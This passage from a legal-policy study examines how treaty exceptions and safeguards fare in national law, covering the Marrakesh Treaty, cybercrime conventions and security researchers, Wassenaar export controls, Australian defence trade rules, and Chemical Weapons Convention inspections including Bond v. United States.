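The two treaties differ in much more than their use of "may" and "shall". Film, music and software companies had a large commercial interest in strong protection for locks, whereas publishers trying to limit the Marrakesh exception could not show the British government any evidence of lost sales. The people who benefit from the Marrakesh exception are easy to identify and attract sympathy, and disability groups campaigned for them. The lecturer, the technician and the parodist are all obstructed by locks but otherwise have little in common.

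By 2013 governments also had years of experience with digital copying, and most had joined a UN convention that requires them to consult people with disabilities on policies that affect them. Helfer and colleagues themselves give much of the credit to campaigners who presented access to books as a human right. They think this changed the debate decisively, during the negotiations and afterwards.

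The optional restrictions offer some evidence for that view. Most governments that could choose whether to add the limits publishers were asking for did not add them. Most would probably have done so if they protected readers only because the treaty forced them to. The United States had also let libraries make free accessible copies since 1996, the year of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, when no treaty required it. For these readers, an exception that treaties permitted but did not require could survive quite well.

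The Marrakesh exception is also much more detailed than Article 10 of the older treaty. A drafter who copies it can assume that it passes the three-step test, while one relying on Article 10 has to write an exception and hope that it passes. Copying therefore lowers *p*, the probability of an accidental breach in the earlier calculation. The Cook Islands and Kyrgyzstan copied parts of the Marrakesh text almost word for word, but they might have done the same with an equally detailed optional clause.

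Comparing the same country before and after a rule became compulsory is a better test. Britain used to have an exception for disabled readers that did not apply if an accessible copy was on sale. The EU directive that implemented the Marrakesh Treaty prohibited this condition, so the British government had to remove it. The government had kept the condition while it was free to do so, and the beneficiaries and publishers were the same as before, so the compulsory rule very probably caused the change in the law. But the compulsion came from the directive, which the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice could enforce. The treaty itself would have let Britain keep the condition, and it has no comparable way of making Nigeria extend its exception beyond blind readers.

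## What happened to research and security testing under cybercrime and export-control agreements?

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computers and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. These testers need software that can also be used to commit crimes. Other researchers look for flaws in products and websites without being asked. Cybercrime treaties require states to punish people who make or supply hacking tools, and export-control agreements require licences to send some of those tools abroad. Both sets of rules can apply to security testers and researchers as well as to criminals.

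### What the Budapest Convention requires

The main cybercrime treaty in force is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which countries outside Europe can also join. Article 6 requires states to punish people who produce, sell, obtain or distribute hacking tools (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). This applies only when the person acts intentionally and "without right", the tool is designed or adapted "primarily" for offences such as illegal access, and the person intends someone to use it for one of those offences. A tester who writes a password-guessing program for a bank that hired her has no such intent.

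Article 6(2) adds that the article "shall not be interpreted as imposing criminal liability" where there is no criminal purpose, and gives "authorised testing or protection" of a computer system as an example. This clause governs how to read Article 6. It does not limit what a state may ban on its own initiative, so it is not a compulsory exception, despite the word "shall". In the earlier notation, it keeps testing tools out of *M*, the acts a state must ban, without putting them into *P*, the acts it must permit.

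The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001), which is not an authoritative interpretation, treats the treaty's offences as a minimum that national law may extend. It also says that the words "without right" already exclude tools made for authorised testing. A national law that omits Article 6(2), the clause protecting such testing, therefore does testers little harm if it keeps the treaty's requirement of criminal intent. If it weakens that requirement, testers may need the clause.

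The treaty gives much less protection to researchers who work without permission. Article 2 requires states to punish intentional access to a computer "without right", but a state may limit the offence to people who get past security measures or who have a "dishonest intent". Requiring dishonest intent would protect a researcher who enters a badly secured website only to warn its owner. A state can easily lose this option, because Article 40 requires the state to claim it when signing or joining the treaty. A state that did not do so could still argue that a defence for honest researchers makes their access rightful, since the Explanatory Report accepts that national defences affect what "without right" means.

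Article 15 requires states to make police powers, such as searching computers and ordering companies to hand over data, subject to safeguards that adequately protect human rights and respect proportionality. It requires judicial or other independent supervision only "as appropriate" to the power concerned. The article may help a researcher whose laptop the police want to search, but it doesn't affect whether her research is a crime.

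### Four laws on hacking tools

None of the four laws below reproduces Article 6(2), though they differ in how much a tester needs it.

| Law | Required state of mind | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Intent that someone use the tool for an offence | Those designed or adapted primarily for an offence |
| United Kingdom, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that such use is likely | Any article, including a program |
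| Germany, Criminal Code, section 202c | Preparing an offence | Programs whose purpose is an offence |
| Japan, Penal Code, article 168-2 | Purpose of running the program on someone else's computer, "without justifiable grounds" | Programs that make a computer act against its user's intentions |
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 478.4 | Intent that someone use the data for a computer offence | Any data, including a program |

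Britain's section 3A departs furthest from the treaty's intent requirement. Parliament added it in 2006 through *Part 5 Miscellaneous*. It makes supplying a tool an offence if the supplier believes that it is "likely to be used" for a computer crime. A tester who puts her password-guessing program on a public website may know that some of the thousands who download it will be criminals. Article 6 doesn't cover her because she doesn't intend them to use it, but she may be liable under section 3A, depending on what "likely" means.

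The first version was also more lenient than Article 6 in one respect, because it punished obtaining a tool only if the person meant to pass it on. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, also covers someone who obtains a tool to commit an offence herself. The treaty had let states exclude that conduct through a reservation, a formal statement that they do not accept part of a treaty. The "likely to be used" wording, which was Britain's own addition, remained after the change.

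Prosecutors have reduced the effect of section 3A through official guidance. Under it, they should consider whether someone developed the tool solely for crime, whether it is on general sale and whether many people use it lawfully. A common testing tool would pass easily, while a new one with few users might not. In effect, applying the clause that the treaty's negotiators wrote is now left to prosecutors' judgement.

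German law stayed closer to the treaty's intent requirement but defined the prohibited tools poorly. Section 202c punishes preparing an offence by making or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit it. Critics objected that a program has no purpose of its own, since criminals and a bank's security testers can use the same password cracker. Australia avoided this problem by covering any program but requiring criminal intent in every case. Its law has no exception for testing because testers without criminal intent do not commit the offence.

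### What happened to the researchers

When section 202c took effect in 2007, the German hacker group Phenoelit took its tools offline, and the developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in Germany. A computer magazine tried to find out how far the law went by reporting the federal office for information security to prosecutors for pointing users to a password cracker. The prosecutors declined to pursue the office.

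In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against section 202c from, among others, a security consultant and a university teacher. It held that the law did not apply to them. A program falls under the section only if someone wrote or altered it intending to commit offences, and that intention must be outwardly visible. The ruling gave testers an interpretation close to Article 6. The unclear wording had already done harm by then, as the disappearance of tools in 2007 shows, though nobody knows how much research Germany lost.

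Japanese police also read their country's wording of the offence broadly. In 2019 they questioned a 13-year-old girl who had posted a link to a web page with a pop-up message that reappeared whenever the visitor closed it. In another case, an appeal court fined a web designer 100,000 yen for putting a script on his site that used visitors' computers to generate cryptocurrency, but the Supreme Court acquitted him in January 2022. Neither was a security researcher, but researchers who study unwanted programs have reason to notice these cases.

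The better-documented convictions are for accessing computers, not for offences involving tools. In 2005 a British court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal and then typed an unusual address into his browser to test whether the appeal's website was genuine. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000. He had found a readable password in a company's software while investigating a fault for a client, and had used it to open a database with the details of several hundred thousand shoppers.

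The treaty lets countries require dishonest intent for the access offence, which might have protected both men, but neither country's law includes that requirement. Britain's offence dates from 1990, before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not cause Cuthbert's conviction, but it also did not stop the older law from applying to people like him.

Evidence that such laws deter research comes mostly from people who want to change them. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the home of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly linking his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack. He would like to examine systems in more detail without worrying about breaking the law. Holmes, in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, argues that the Act does daily damage and cites an estimated £27 billion in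 annual losses from cybercrime. The estimate does not show how much of that loss researchers would have prevented under a different statute.

Some governments have since given honest researchers more legal protection. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that a Portuguese law of 2025 protects good-faith security work done without explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find weaknesses, must report them immediately and must not install malware or disrupt the system. They have ten days after the problem is fixed to delete any data they obtained. Portugal is a party to the Budapest Convention, which evidently did not prevent this exception.

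CyberUp, which campaigns to reform the British Act, also lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States as places that protect researchers, but the protections vary widely in strength. The American one is a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith researchers. A later administration can withdraw it, and it does not prevent companies from suing.

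Britain has moved more slowly. Its government had been reviewing the Act since 2021, and Holmes and other members of the House of Lords tried to add a defence for researchers through a bill on crime and policing. In 2026 the government said in the King's Speech that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill, which would also give the police new powers. CyberUp wants a defence for researchers who meet certain conditions, including that their work does more good than harm. Researchers could use this defence in court, but they might still be prosecuted.

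### Duties and options in the UN convention

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a second cybercrime treaty, meant for the whole world, after a process that Russia had started. The negotiators reused much of the Budapest text, including the clause on authorised testing. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) shows which protections they made mandatory and which they left optional.

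| Article | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6(1) | States must implement the convention consistently with their human rights obligations | Duty |
| 21(4) | Defendants must receive a fair trial and the rights of the defence | Duty |
| 24 | Police powers need safeguards and must respect proportionality | Duty, but independent review applies "as appropriate" and under domestic law |
| 7(2), 8(2) | Illegal access and interception can require dishonest or criminal intent | Option |
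| 9(2) | Interference with data can require serious harm | Option |
| 11(2) | Article 11 does not itself make authorised testing tools criminal | Rule on reading the article |
| 53(3)(e) | States can recognise the contributions of security researchers | Option |

The provision on security researchers is the weakest. It appears in a list of preventive measures that states "may" take. It covers researchers only to the extent that domestic law already permits their work, so a state could praise them in a policy paper and still prosecute them. It also applies only if their sole aim is to improve security, and only to products, services and customers within the country.

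Article 59(2) lets states adopt "more strict or severe measures" than the convention provides, in nearly the same words as the 1961 drug convention. A parliament could therefore copy Britain's "likely to be used" test without breaching Article 11. Human rights law would still limit such measures, but it probably protects a researcher who publishes a warning about a flaw better than one who entered somebody's computer to find it.

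States argued over the convention's human rights duties until the last negotiating session in August 2024, when Iran asked for a vote to delete Article 6(2) and lost by 102 votes to 23. The article provides that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of rights such as freedom of expression. Supporters of the safeguards could fairly count the vote as a success, but critics say the convention gives governments extensive powers at once and leaves the details of protection to each country's law. States must apply those powers to collecting electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes unrelated to hacking.

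Enforcement of the duties is also doubtful. Article 63 lets a party take an unsettled dispute with another party to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but it also lets states opt out of this procedure. According to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, all three states that have ratified the convention opted out. In the earlier calculation, *d*, what a state loses by wrongly restricting protected conduct, is therefore small for them even where the convention requires them to protect that conduct.

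Those three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, and their declarations give an early view of how states will use the options. Azerbaijan used several. It will treat illegal access as a crime only if the offender gets past security measures and intends to obtain data or has some other dishonest or criminal intent, and data interference only if it causes serious harm. It will also handle minor offences involving hacking tools outside the criminal law. These reservations probably match its existing code, in which case they would have been easy to draft. Qatar rejected the convention's three articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and national values.

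Viet Nam declared that the UN Convention against Cybercrime is not self-executing, so any protection for security testers there will have to come from national law. VNA's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) reports that in June the government was still developing its national implementation plan.

The convention will take effect only after 40 ratifications. The United Nations' list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in the summer of 2026, including the European Union. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, put the number at 96 in early December, with ratifications still at three. The United States has not signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) reports that Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament by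 the end of 2026, with reservations. There is not yet a body of national laws that would show which exceptions survive, so the laws made under the Budapest Convention are the best guide to how parliaments will treat the same wording.

Governments are discussing a protocol, an additional treaty that would expand the convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to make technical-support providers potentially liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. This threshold is lower than Britain's, which requires the supplier to hold a belief about criminal use. Russia proposed a catch-all offence for other harmful unlawful acts committed through computers. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before adding offences. If something like the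 Chinese proposal became mandatory, the treaty itself would require what Britain chose to do in 2006.

### Wassenaar and the control on intrusion software

Export controls apply even to a tester whose work is legal at home. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, a political understanding now among 42 states, members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that exporters should need a licence to sell abroad. Each member applies the lists through its own laws. Because the arrangement is not a treaty, a member that controls too much or too little breaks at most a political promise.

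In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences in order to extract data or run outside instructions. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The controls covered systems and programs for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the "technology" (in export law, know-how) for developing it. The members left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, partly so that travelling with an infected laptop would not count as exporting a controlled item.

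Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a phone, writes a short program to prove it exists, and wants to explain to the manufacturer's engineers in Seoul how the program works. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Wassenaar's general exclusions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain do not clearly cover it, because her work has a practical aim and she is keeping the flaw secret until the company fixes it. She could avoid the control by publishing everything at once, but that would also help criminals. This problem came from the agreed text, so any member that copied the text faithfully would have had the problem too.

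The American proposal of May 2015 made matters worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the Commerce Department, wanted to require licences for every destination except Canada and allow almost none of the usual licence exceptions. It also said it would refuse by default to license items that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the product's maker. The United States chose these conditions itself, since Wassenaar had specified what to control but left licensing conditions to its members.

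The bureau received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Companies also pointed out that American law treats sharing know-how with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so a security team with engineers of several nationalities might need licences to hold a meeting.

The EU had put the same entries on its control list at the end of 2014 with far less protest, which suggests that the American additions explain much of the anger, though not all of it. In 2015 the technology company HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers were to demonstrate flaws in phones, because of complications with Japan's export rules. In Italy, by contrast, the control failed to restrain a company it was meant to restrain. The authorities gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence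 to export to dozens of countries and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak had exposed its customers.

The United States did not adopt its proposal. In 2016 it asked the other members to change the text and included security specialists in its delegation, such as Katie Moussouris, who had run programmes for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the entries on software, mainly to programs that create, deliver or command intrusion software.

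The researcher in Texas could now write to Seoul. Anyone selling a sophisticated testing program abroad still had to check the list, because the two exclusions cover know-how but not programs. This limit also came from the agreed text.

The United States finally published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule kept the 2017 exclusions and added a national exception that lets exporters send the remaining controlled items to most destinations without a licence. The exception does not cover exports to certain government customers, or exports where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to attack a computer without its owner's permission. Small companies must still work out whether a foreign university or utility counts as part of a government. But this time the national rule was considerably milder than the agreed list, as the arrangement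 allows.

The episode took eight years and ended with changes to both the international text and the American rule. Researchers had unusual advantages, none of which were available to cancer patients who needed morphine. Large companies shared the researchers' interest, the American government published a draft and invited comments, and the members of Wassenaar could amend the list by consensus without ratification by 42 parliaments.

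### Australia's research exclusions

Australian universities faced a similar problem with the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012. Australia already controlled exports of physical goods, and the Act extended the controls to know-how and software sent abroad electronically, using a list that includes the Wassenaar entries. The list kept Wassenaar's exclusions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain, so someone comparing the two lists would have found nothing missing.

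But the Act also restricted publishing controlled technology, which undermined the exclusion for public information, because a paper enters the public domain only once it is published. A scientist could need a permit to publish her own controlled formula, even though she could read one in a foreign journal without a permit. The exclusion for basic research was also narrow. It covered work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, but not work with a practical aim, which includes much of engineering and computer science. Cryptographers worried that ordinary collaboration with colleagues overseas could become a crime.

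The problem came partly from Wassenaar's definition of basic research and partly from Australia's publication offence, which Wassenaar did not require. Parliament had delayed the criminal penalties while a group led by the country's chief scientist tested the rules with universities, and it amended the Act in 2015 before the penalties took effect. Researchers could then publish dual-use technology without a permit unless the defence minister prohibited it, and could share it with others in preparation for publication. They still needed a permit to publish military technology.

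Amendments in 2024 tightened Australia's controls again. Under the AUKUS defence partnership with Britain and the United States, Australia wanted its companies to receive American military technology without individual licences. Congress had made this conditional on Australia having export controls comparable to America's. Parliament therefore made it an offence to give controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia without a permit, and regulated some later transfers between foreign countries. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The government exempted citizens of about two dozen countries from the restriction on transfers inside Australia, so a laboratory in Melbourne can now explain a controlled process to a Japanese doctoral student more easily than to a Chinese one.

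Universities objected while the bill was before parliament, and the final Act excludes "fundamental research". This exclusion is wider than Wassenaar's because it covers applied as well as basic research. It applies only if the researchers intend to disclose the results or would ordinarily publish them, and if nobody has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons. If the Melbourne laboratory studies a new sensor and plans to publish its results, the Chinese student can take part. If a defence agency funds the same study and reserves the right to block publication, the exclusion does not apply, even if the agency never uses that right.

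American pressure thus had a different result here than in the patent agreements, where trading partners adopted stronger protection and often lost exceptions. American export law has long excluded fundamental research, so an Australian government that wanted comparable controls could add the exclusion without endangering American approval. The universities' lobbying probably mattered too, since they had negotiated over the Act for more than a decade and had already won changes in 2015. The penalties under the new offences have applied only since March 2025, so it is too early to tell whether laboratories rely on the exclusion or stop admitting students who might need a permit.

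## What happens to inspection duties and their safeguards in arms-control treaties?

Laboratories face export controls, and some arms-control treaties also require them to admit foreign inspectors. The inspectors may ask to see the government's own arsenals and military laboratories, so the officials who write the implementing law have a direct stake in its safeguards. Few of them had such a stake in the rules on morphine or password-cracking tools.

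The main case is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the parties' declarations and sends the inspectors.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as its type and quantity fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A waterworks may therefore use chlorine, which becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb to choke people. A company that stored tonnes of nerve agent, supposedly for medical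 research, would fail the test on quantity.

The negotiators wrote the exception into the definition of the banned object, so a national law that copies the definition also copies the exception.

The chemist from the invented toxin treaty would do fairly well under this real treaty. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals, but the treaty permits research on it. Her government does not have to declare her laboratory if it makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine.

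A government could still ban a chemist's ricin research. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the right to use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes to states, not to individual chemists, so a state that bans such research at home is mostly giving up its own right. But the Convention limits strict national measures more than the drug conventions or the UN cybercrime convention, which expressly allow stricter measures. Under Article XI, parties may not use the Convention as grounds for measures that it neither provides for nor permits. They also may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with its obligations and would impede peaceful chemistry. A state that banned all ricin research and claimed that the Convention required the ban would arguably breach Article XI. In practice, developing countries have cited the article mainly against the Australia Group,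 through which exporting states coordinate their controls on chemicals, but the group has continued to operate.

### Declarations and inspections

Within 30 days of joining, each state must declare any chemical weapons it has and the industrial plants the treaty covers. It then reports on the plants every year. The treaty sorts chemicals into three Schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 contains those that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

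A state that wanted to cheat would probably do so somewhere it had not declared. Any party may therefore request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state must permit it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that these inspections complement the routine visits. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

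*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the following timetable for an undeclared site where the two sides cannot agree on the inspection boundary.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the accused state which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after they land | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
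| 24 hours after they land | The state proposes a different boundary, which must include the whole area requested |
| 36 hours after they land | The state brings the inspectors to that boundary |
| 72 hours after they reach it | The state's boundary becomes final |
| 108 hours after they land | The state gives access inside |

A reluctant state can keep inspectors outside a building for four and a half days. The inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving the site, but not staff or their private cars, so someone could carry a small flask past them.

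Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. In the treaty's first 25 years, no state asked for a challenge inspection, partly because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser.

### Managed access and confidentiality

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Suppose one state accuses another of hiding nerve agent in a shipyard that builds submarines. The yard may remove papers from the offices, cover the hull and log off its computers. It may restrict tests of wipe samples to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The inspectors could learn whether the yard holds nerve agent without learning how quiet the submarine is. A similar arrangement might let inspectors into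 an AI data centre without showing them the models.

Whenever a state restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is withholding has nothing to do with the accusation. If the yard covers a tank, for example, the state could lift part of the cover. This duty makes it hard to use the safeguard to avoid the inspection altogether.

Paragraph 41 also requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures. Under managed access, the state may take measures necessary to protect national security. It may not use either provision to hide a violation. The paragraph is in an annex, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes bind the parties as fully as the articles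 do.

Few treaties accommodate national constitutions in this way, and a state normally cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach. Here the negotiators adjusted the duty in advance, so a state can obey its own rules on searches without breaking the treaty.

The Confidentiality Annex protects what the inspectors learn. They may ask only for the information they need, and must not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The annex is weaker on remedies. The OPCW can discipline an inspector who sells a company's formula, and in serious cases its head may waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution, but the organisation is not liable, so a company must seek compensation under national law.

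### What national laws contain

The OPCW asks parties every year what their laws cover. According to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported an implementing law by the end of July 2025. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. The laws of the other 36 covered some of these measures. The remaining 27 parties had reported no law.

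The OPCW also publishes figures for individual provisions. The table leaves out partial coverage, which is rare for most of them.

| Provision in national law | Parties in 2013 | Parties in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of chemical weapons | 123 | 148 |
| Definition of permitted purposes | 96 | 139 |
| Inspectors' access to facilities | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

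In 2013 at least 27 states had defined chemical weapons in their law without fully defining the purposes for which toxic chemicals may be used. By 2025 that gap had shrunk to nine states. Review may have contributed, since under new criteria the parties agreed in 2013, the OPCW asks about both definitions and advises states on what is missing. FATF's assessors, by contrast, paid little attention to whether countries were too strict with charities. But the OPCW figures rely on states' own reports, and some of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. For the 57 states that did not answer the 2025 request, the OPCW generally kept their earlier answers.

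Surprisingly, more states report protecting confidential information than report giving inspectors full access, so at least nine countries have adopted the safeguard without the duty. One innocent explanation is that many states already had general laws on official secrets. Others have no chemical plants to declare and may see no urgent need to regulate inspections, although any country can be subject to a challenge inspection.

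Some national laws are thorough, even in small states. The contents list of Kiribati's statute on PacLII, a database of Pacific law, includes a definition of "purposes not prohibited under the Convention" and a division on access by international inspectors. India's Act, published by NACWC, the national authority for the treaty, reproduces the treaty's definitions, including the notes in brackets. Australia's Act, in the Australian Government (2014) compilation, has separate sections on managed access and on facility agreements, which settle in advance what inspectors may see at a particular plant.

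#### Laws built on a list of chemicals

A legislator can also replace the test of purpose with a list of chemicals. Lists are attractive because a customs officer or a judge can check a chemical's name more easily than somebody's intentions. But the treaty states that its Schedules only identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons.

Suppose a country bans the chemicals on Schedule 1, with no exceptions and no other prohibitions. Someone who releases chlorine in a crowded station commits no offence under that law, because chlorine is not on any Schedule. The law also criminalises a chemist who uses a little ricin to develop an antidote. In the earlier notation, the ban *B* misses part of *M*, the conduct that the state must forbid, and also covers research that the treaty permits.

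The OPCW has no category for laws that rely on a list alone, but its other categories give a rough upper limit on their number. Of the states that have a law, 21 remain after subtracting those that define permitted purposes fully or in part. Some of these may not need a definition, for instance because their courts apply the treaty's own.

Lists also go out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not then on any Schedule. It was still a chemical weapon under the test of purpose. The parties later added novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of 82 parties whose law covered the change, either through an amendment or automatically, and of 12 that were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not reported. A statute that reprints the treaty's list, instead of referring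 to the list as amended, becomes outdated when the list changes, which is the same problem as the fixed date in Burundi's patent law.

### The exemptions that the United States added

In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with challenge inspections that no party could refuse. The finished treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents feared foreign spying on companies and weapons laboratories. In 1997 the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. Congress wrote several of these conditions into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

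The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so if the owner of a site refuses consent, the government needs a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge issues an administrative warrant if the treaty covers the plant, without evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, which the judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning evidence that makes an offence reasonably likely.

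Paragraph 41 allows for this. The 108 hours also give the government time to find a judge. The difficult case is an accusation based on secret intelligence that the accusing state will not show to an American court. If the judge then refuses the warrant, the United States must try to answer the accusation by other means, such as records or interviews, and the inspectors can still take air and soil samples around the site. Paragraph 41 appears only in the rules on challenge inspections, so it is less certain whether it applies to routine visits, but this matters little in practice because an administrative warrant is so easy to get.

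Critics object much more to the President's power to refuse an inspection. Under the Act, the President can refuse one at any facility in the United States after determining that it "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty contains no such right. Article IX obliges each party to permit a challenge inspection, and the security measures in paragraph 41 operate within managed access, so a state may cover a machine but may not refuse inspectors entry. "May pose a threat" is also a much lower standard than the treaty's "necessary". Critics call the provision a disguised reservation, which would violate Article XXII's ban on reservations to the treaty's articles.

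Defenders of the president's power to refuse inspections reply that it is discretionary, that Congress tied it to the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, and that the treaty already recognises national security. The first argument is sound as long as the power goes unused, because the United States would breach the treaty only if a president refused an inspection outright. The other two arguments would not excuse such a refusal.

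Congress also prohibited sending samples from inspections to laboratories outside the United States. Under the treaty, inspectors should preferably analyze samples on site, but they may send them elsewhere if they think it necessary. The OPCW must then have the samples tested by at least two laboratories, which it chooses from those it has approved. Defenders say that the ban protects trade secrets, which a foreign laboratory could extract from a sample. They can add that the OPCW has approved American laboratories, so it could comply with both the treaty and the ban by choosing those. Critics answer that a government accused of making nerve agent should not have its own laboratories decide whether it did. If the OPCW chose a laboratory abroad, the ban would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

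The danger is clearer if we imagine another country copying the Act. If Washington suspected that country of producing sarin, that country's president could refuse the inspection, or admit the inspectors but insist that national laboratories test the samples. The United States could hardly complain about either rule, having adopted both itself.

Other American additions are easier to reconcile with the treaty. The Act lets companies sue the US government over losses that inspections cause, which fills the gap in the Confidentiality Annex. It also exempts companies' confidential information from release under freedom-of-information law and states that the criminal ban does not cover personal self-defence devices such as pepper spray. The Senate's conditions allowed American troops to keep using riot control agents in some peacekeeping operations. The treaty bans these agents as a "method of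 warfare" but does not define the phrase, so the Senate was using a flexibility in the treaty. Other governments may read the phrase more strictly.

### A faithful copy and a jealous wife

Congress followed the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word in its criminal ban on private conduct. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide how broadly to read that definition.

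Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Over several months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder and suffered only a burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

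Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They had a strong case under the wording of the Act, since both chemicals were toxic and she had used them for revenge, which is not a peaceful purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine justices sided with Bond, six of them by reading the Act narrowly. In the United States, the states normally prosecute assaults, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a court should not assume that Congress wanted to change this unless it said so clearly. He found the Act's definition too broad to be clear, since on the prosecutors' reading a parent who thought of killing the family goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He therefore gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which does not cover what Bond did. He also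 saw no sign that the countries that made the treaty were concerned with crimes like hers, which Pennsylvania could have punished as assault.

The other three justices thought that the Act plainly covered Bond and that Congress had no power to pass such a law. Their reading of the text is probably the more natural one. But the words had a different effect once Congress moved them from the treaty to the criminal code. Between states, "peaceful purposes" are the opposite of war, whereas in a quarrel between two neighbours, almost any malicious use of a household chemical falls outside the exception.

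The case shows a danger in copying a treaty's wording, which otherwise protects exceptions well. Congress had dropped nothing from the definition, yet a private person faced a penalty designed for chemical attacks. The Court's remedy also carries a risk, because the Court did not say exactly how deadly or widespread an attack must be before the federal offence applies. If judges set that level too high, American law might fail to punish acts that the treaty requires it to punish. There is little sign of this so far. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an Ohio man who had kept homemade ricin in his freezer.

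### The American protocol on nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other party must do without them and accept inspections of its nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage. To reassure them, the United States offered in 1967 to accept inspections of its own nuclear activities too, except those with direct national security significance.

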